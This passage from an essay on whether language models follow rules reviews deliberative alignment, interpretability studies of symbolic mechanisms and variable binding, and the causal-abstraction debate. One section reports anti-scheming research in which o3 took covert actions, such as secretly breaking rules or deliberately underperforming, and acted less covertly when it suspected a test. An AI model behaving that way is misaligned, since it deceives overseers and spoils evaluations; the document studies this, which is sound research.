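Results were mixed for newer models. Gemini 3 Pro responded to precedent but not to sympathy, while Llama 4 Scout responded to both. GPT-4.1 went against the precedent at one randomness setting and followed it at another. Posner and Saran think some newer models may have responded to sympathy because they could read all the documents in full, whereas GPT-4o needed summaries of the longest ones. But the details about the defendant's character were in the briefs and the statement of facts, which GPT-4o did read in full.

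Posner and Saran also doubt that GPT-4o is the better judge, because it decided like a student. They argue that experienced judges know when applying a rule would lead to a bad result. Such judgement is welcome in a case like Fuller's truck. But nobody designed the rule about specific direction to punish rude defendants, so the judges' departure from the law here doesn't look like a wise exception.

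### Training on the text of the policy

A guard receives its policy with every case. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how to train a reasoning model to remember the policy and reason about it without having it in the prompt. They first put OpenAI's safety policy in the prompt and had a model write out how it applied to a request, then answer. A second model, also given the policy, picked out the good responses. Guan and colleagues then removed the policy from the prompt and trained the model to produce the same reasoning and answers. Finally, they trained it further on new requests, using the second model to score its answers against the policy.

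This seems closer to teaching a rule than just rewarding good answers, since the model learns to recall the rule and draw a conclusion from it. The conclusion may still not depend on the rule, as the results on naming laws show. This training also makes the dependence harder to test, because an experimenter can easily delete a rule from a guard's prompt but has to retrain a model to remove a rule it has memorised.

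Bronson Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), examined how far such training carries over to new situations. They trained OpenAI's o3 on a short set of principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then evaluated it in more than 180 settings very different from its training. Before the training, o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases, compared with 0.4% afterwards.

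The effect reached beyond the examples in the training data. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and Schoen and colleagues showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising tests rather than from the principles.

We also don't know how much the content of the principles mattered, since a model that had learned only to be more open in general would have improved too. The shop could test this by training two copies of its assistant on policies that differ in one rule, such as whether late returns of faulty goods qualify for a refund. If the copies have learned what the policies require, they should give different answers about the kettle that never heated water and the same answer about the one that works.

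## Whether models contain anything like rules and variables

Two assistants could give the same answer about every kettle even if one works out what the policy requires and the other relies on associations. More test cases may eventually reveal the difference, but researchers can also look inside a neural network and change its internal states while it runs.

A network that reads "cup moon cup, fish lamp" has to continue with "fish", because the third word of the example repeats the first. After "cup moon moon, fish lamp", it should continue with "lamp". Researchers call these patterns ABA and ABB. The network could solve the task by comparing the words. But if "cup" and "fish" only play the A role in training, and "moon" and "lamp" only the B role, the network could instead memorise which words are A words, without comparing any.

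Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained some small networks on words that switched roles freely and others on words with fixed roles. Both kinds did almost perfectly on new prompts like those in training. They then changed each network's internal state at the third word, subtracting the average state for one pattern and adding the average for the other. This changed 98% of answers to what the other pattern requires in the networks trained with free role-switching, but almost none in those trained with fixed roles.

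The contrast may be exaggerated, because Li and Webb made this measurement on prompts that reversed the words' usual roles, and a network that relies on associations can fail on such prompts anyway. Another of their comparisons avoids this problem, because all the words could play either role and each network was tested when it first reached 95% accuracy. The intervention changed about 5% of answers in networks trained on 100 different words and nearly all answers in networks trained on 500 or more, so equally accurate networks can differ a great deal inside.

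### Changing a state and watching the answer

Each layer of a language model has many attention heads, which copy different information between tokens. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 5,120 heads in total.

Researchers use activation patching to find out what an attention head contributes. They save the head's output on one prompt, insert it while the model processes another prompt, and see how the answer changes. This is a stronger test than finding that a state varies with the rule, because a state can vary with the rule without affecting the answer.

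Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used patching to study how models complete ABA and ABB patterns. Each prompt had two complete examples and an unfinished third, built from random tokens such as "iac" and "ptest". Llama 3.1 70B got 95% right. Yang and colleagues proposed that it does this in three stages:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words in each example and mark the last one by its role, A or B.
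2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use these marks to predict the role of the missing word.
3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the word with that role in the unfinished example and copy it.

The test of the first two stages uses a pair of prompts like these, shortened here to one example each:

| Prompt | Example | Unfinished part | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ABA) | cup moon cup | fish lamp | fish |
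| Donor (ABB) | moon cup cup | lamp fish | fish |
| Original with a state from the donor | cup moon cup | fish lamp | lamp, if the state carries the rule |

The examples end in the same word, and both prompts have the same right answer. If the transplanted state carried only a particular word, the answer should stay "fish". If it carried the rule, the model should apply ABB to "fish lamp" and answer "lamp", which is wrong for both original prompts. Patching shifted the model towards "lamp" both in early layers at the last word of each example and in middle layers at the end of the prompt.

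For the third stage, Yang and colleagues kept the rule the same but changed the words in the unfinished part, so that the donor prompt ended in "lamp fish" and its answer was "lamp". States from late layers shifted the original answer towards "lamp", as expected if they carried the word itself. A state that meant "repeat the first word" would have left the answer unchanged.

The heads also drew information from the expected places. For instance, the abstraction heads connected the third word to the first in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. When Yang and colleagues disabled heads of any of the three kinds, starting with the most important, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they started with the least important, they had to disable nearly all of them to get the same effect.

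They found all three kinds of head in the nine models they tested from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Four versions of the older GPT-2 did badly at the task and showed no robust sign of abstraction heads.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the same stages in three smaller models and used them to change a model's output. The prompt "fish lamp" contains no pattern to continue, and Gemma 2-2B hardly ever repeated either word. When Wessel inserted the outputs of 16 heads from a run with ten ABA examples, the model repeated the first word 56% of the time. With outputs from ten ABB examples, it repeated the second word 73% of the time. Some of these heads may have carried the answer itself, but in the ABA case, inserting only the retrieval heads' outputs made the model repeat the first word just 18% of the time. The prompt was the same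 both times, so the inserted states must have determined which rule the model applied.

### How a network learns to look up a variable

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, tracked a small language model through its training. The model had to read 17-line programs and report the value of a variable. For example, if a program contains the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, the value of z is 8. The model had to follow chains of up to four assignments and ignore many irrelevant lines.

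For the first 800 training steps, the model learned little more than that the answer is a digit, and got about 12% right. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, because it learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often worked because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. After about 14,000 steps, accuracy began to rise again, and it eventually passed 99.9% on programs the model hadn't seen.

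To find out how the trained model did this, the researchers changed the starting digit, say from 8 to 3, and copied internal states from the model's run on the changed program into its run on the original. A state that carries the value should make the model answer 3. The value moved along the chain from the line that defines b to the line that defines q, and so on to the question. One attention head took part in two different steps, which suggests a general operation rather than a separate response for each step. Swapping only the part of a state that encoded the digit had the predicted effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the part that encoded the variable's name had the predicted effect in 87%.

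When the answer was on the first line, the model usually still used its first shortcut, sending the number straight to the end. It used the general method only when the shortcut would have failed. This doesn't necessarily count against the claim that it follows the program. A clerk who approves routine refunds at a glance, but checks the dates when something looks unusual, still follows the policy. In chains of four assignments, however, the researchers couldn't trace the value past the second step, although the model still answered correctly, so part of its method remains unexplained.

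### Copying a pattern or doing the task

A model that learns from ordinary text may not settle on the general method so neatly. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested versions of the OLMo3 models saved during pretraining. Some prompts contained solved arithmetic problems whose answers happened to count upwards, such as 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3. The next problem was 68 − 60. The right answer is 8, but a model that continues the pattern will answer 4.

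The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3 got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call this "mode-hopping". The model's results on ordinary tests, including arithmetic problems, stayed stable, so it had probably not forgotten how to subtract. Wen and colleagues scored each question by comparing the probabilities of the two answers, so a shift in the balance between two methods could have caused the collapse.

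In another test, the models had to count letters after seeing examples that all had the same answer. The version with 7 billion parameters copied that answer almost every time throughout pretraining. The larger version counted the letters more often, but could suddenly go back to copying. Wen and colleagues conclude that larger models have the same problem on harder tasks.

The examples fit "count upwards" as well as "do the sum", so copying the pattern is also a way of continuing them. We choose the sum because "68 − 60" already means something to us. So the models that answered 4 had picked up a regularity, but it overrode the subtraction in the question.

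The swings make it risky to generalise from a test of one model, because the result may depend on when its developers stopped pretraining. Further training doesn't necessarily remove the difference. Wen and colleagues trained two saved versions on the same mathematical material, and the one that had been better at resisting misleading patterns scored 36.3% on a hard science test, compared with 29.8% for the other.

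Their explanation is that general methods compete with shallow ones for limited space in the network, and that recent training data determine which prevails. They could stabilise the model's behaviour in either direction by choosing the data for further training, but they observed only that behaviour and didn't identify the competing mechanisms. The small model that kept its first-line shortcut is a clearer example of two methods inside one network.

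### A symbol system or something close to one

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that systematic thought needs symbols with parts. Yang and colleagues see their results as support for this, since the models seem to have acquired an abstract ability only by developing a form of symbol processing. But the results also count against the idea that someone has to build symbol processing into a network. Li and Webb found the same response to swapped roles even in networks without attention heads, and in their experiments varied training data mattered more than the network's design.

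A defender of the classical view can reply that these networks merely implement a classical symbol system, in which a variable works the same way whatever its value. Wessel tested this by taking the middle stage's outputs on prompts that shared no words with the new prompt. In Llama 3.1-8B, these outputs worked about as well as those from prompts with matching words. For the ABA pattern, they had about two-thirds as much effect in Gemma 2-2B and half as much in Qwen 3-4B. In those two models, the rule seems to depend partly on the words that illustrated it.

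Yang and colleagues also found traces of particular words in the "variables" they identified. Yet a decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB with one set of words was more than 98% accurate with a completely different set, so part of the model's state must represent the rule in the same way for different words. For analogies based on opposites and synonyms, they found the same three stages, but the work was divided differently among the heads. This looks more like several mechanisms with a similar structure than one general-purpose rule interpreter.

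McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give the classical view more support. They used tensor products, Smolensky's method for combining words with their positions, to approximate the internal states of seven language models, and the models' behaviour remained largely unchanged. They could also edit the state for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that a model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. But both sides can claim this result, because Smolensky, a co-author, originally proposed tensor products as an alternative to classical symbols.

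Other tasks may need less structure. In Gao and Gao (2026), *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, models saw sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for pleasant remarks, and had to label a new sentence. The state at each label stored the kind of sentence that came before it. Later attention heads matched the new sentence with these stored kinds and copied the corresponding label. Gao and Gao call this "gated associative lookup". Replacing one complaint with another hardly affected the answer, so the lookup is more abstract than remembering particular sentences. But it is more like looking up past cases than applying a stated rule. When the labels were meaningful words, their usual meaning also influenced the answer through something outside this mechanism, which may be related to the trouble models have with redefined words.

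In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) suggest that symbols describe the problem a mind or network has to solve, while the network's processes only approximate a symbolic solution. They expect the truth to lie between the view that networks implement symbol systems and the view that networks make symbols unnecessary. This intermediate view best fits the evidence so far, although how close a network comes to a symbol system seems to vary with the model and the task.

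Following a rule may not require a perfect symbol system. If a state carries the rule from one case to another, and changing that state changes the behaviour accordingly, the behaviour depends on the rule even if the state also contains traces of particular words. However, the models in the pattern and labelling experiments inferred their rules from examples, so we can't assume that they handle a written policy in the same way.

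### Whether "variable" is only an interpretation

Researchers attribute variables to a network by choosing a simple program, deciding which of the network's internal states correspond to the program's variables, and describing the network in those terms. Searle, who thought that computation depends on an observer, could say that the variables exist only in the researchers' description.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, answer this kind of objection by requiring a description to get the effects of interventions right. Let L be the network and H the program, and let τ translate the network's states into the program's. For every relevant change i to the network, there must be a corresponding change ω(i) to the program such that:

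τ(the result of running L after i) = the result of running H after ω(i)

Suppose the program has a variable for the rule, and changing it from ABA to ABB changes the program's answer from "fish" to "lamp". The program correctly describes the network only if changing the corresponding state in the network changes the network's answer in the same way. The wall that Searle described as running WordStar would presumably fail this test.

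This requirement is too weak if the translation can be as complicated as we like. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, some translation will match any network to any algorithm. They also found translations that scored 100% for language models with random parameters on a task of completing sentences such as "When Ann and Bob went out, Bob gave a drink to". An untrained model can't do this task, so the translation must have supplied the apparent structure. Limiting translations to simple linear ones avoids the problem, but researchers don't know whether networks store everything linearly.

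Most of the experiments on ABA and ABB are less vulnerable, because they hardly use a translation. Yang and colleagues moved the heads' outputs without altering them, as did Wessel, while Li and Webb added a simple average difference. The researchers still chose which heads to study and what to call them. But if they had chosen poorly, they would have failed to predict what happened with new words, and the same kind of analysis gave a largely negative result for GPT-2. Calling something a "variable" is therefore an interpretation that experiments can refute. The experiments won't satisfy Kripke's sceptic, since each intervention reveals only one more disposition.

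### Why a variable need not refer to anything outside the text

The tokens in the ABA and ABB prompts were arbitrary, so the model could complete the pattern without knowing what any of them stood for. The variable A gave it access to a token elsewhere in the prompt. Yang and colleagues compare the variable to a pointer, which in computing is a symbol that gives the location of stored data. A pointer fits Newell and Simon's notion of designation, but this one leads only to another symbol.

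Patching shows how a state affects what the model writes, and sometimes which part of the prompt produced it, but it doesn't test whether the state is connected to anything beyond the text. Geiger and colleagues point out that what a state represents depends on its causes as well as its effects. For a state to be about kettles, we would expect some of those causes to trace back to actual kettles. Coelho Mollo and Millière also require the right training history, so even their case for grounding in Othello-GPT didn't rest on an intervention alone.

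Suppose researchers found a state in the shop's assistant that held the number of days between a purchase and a refund request, and that changing it from 41 to 12 made the assistant grant a refund it had refused. This would be strong evidence that the assistant was using the 30-day limit. But the same mechanism could decide whether a library book was overdue, and the experiment wouldn't show whether the 41 represented days at all.
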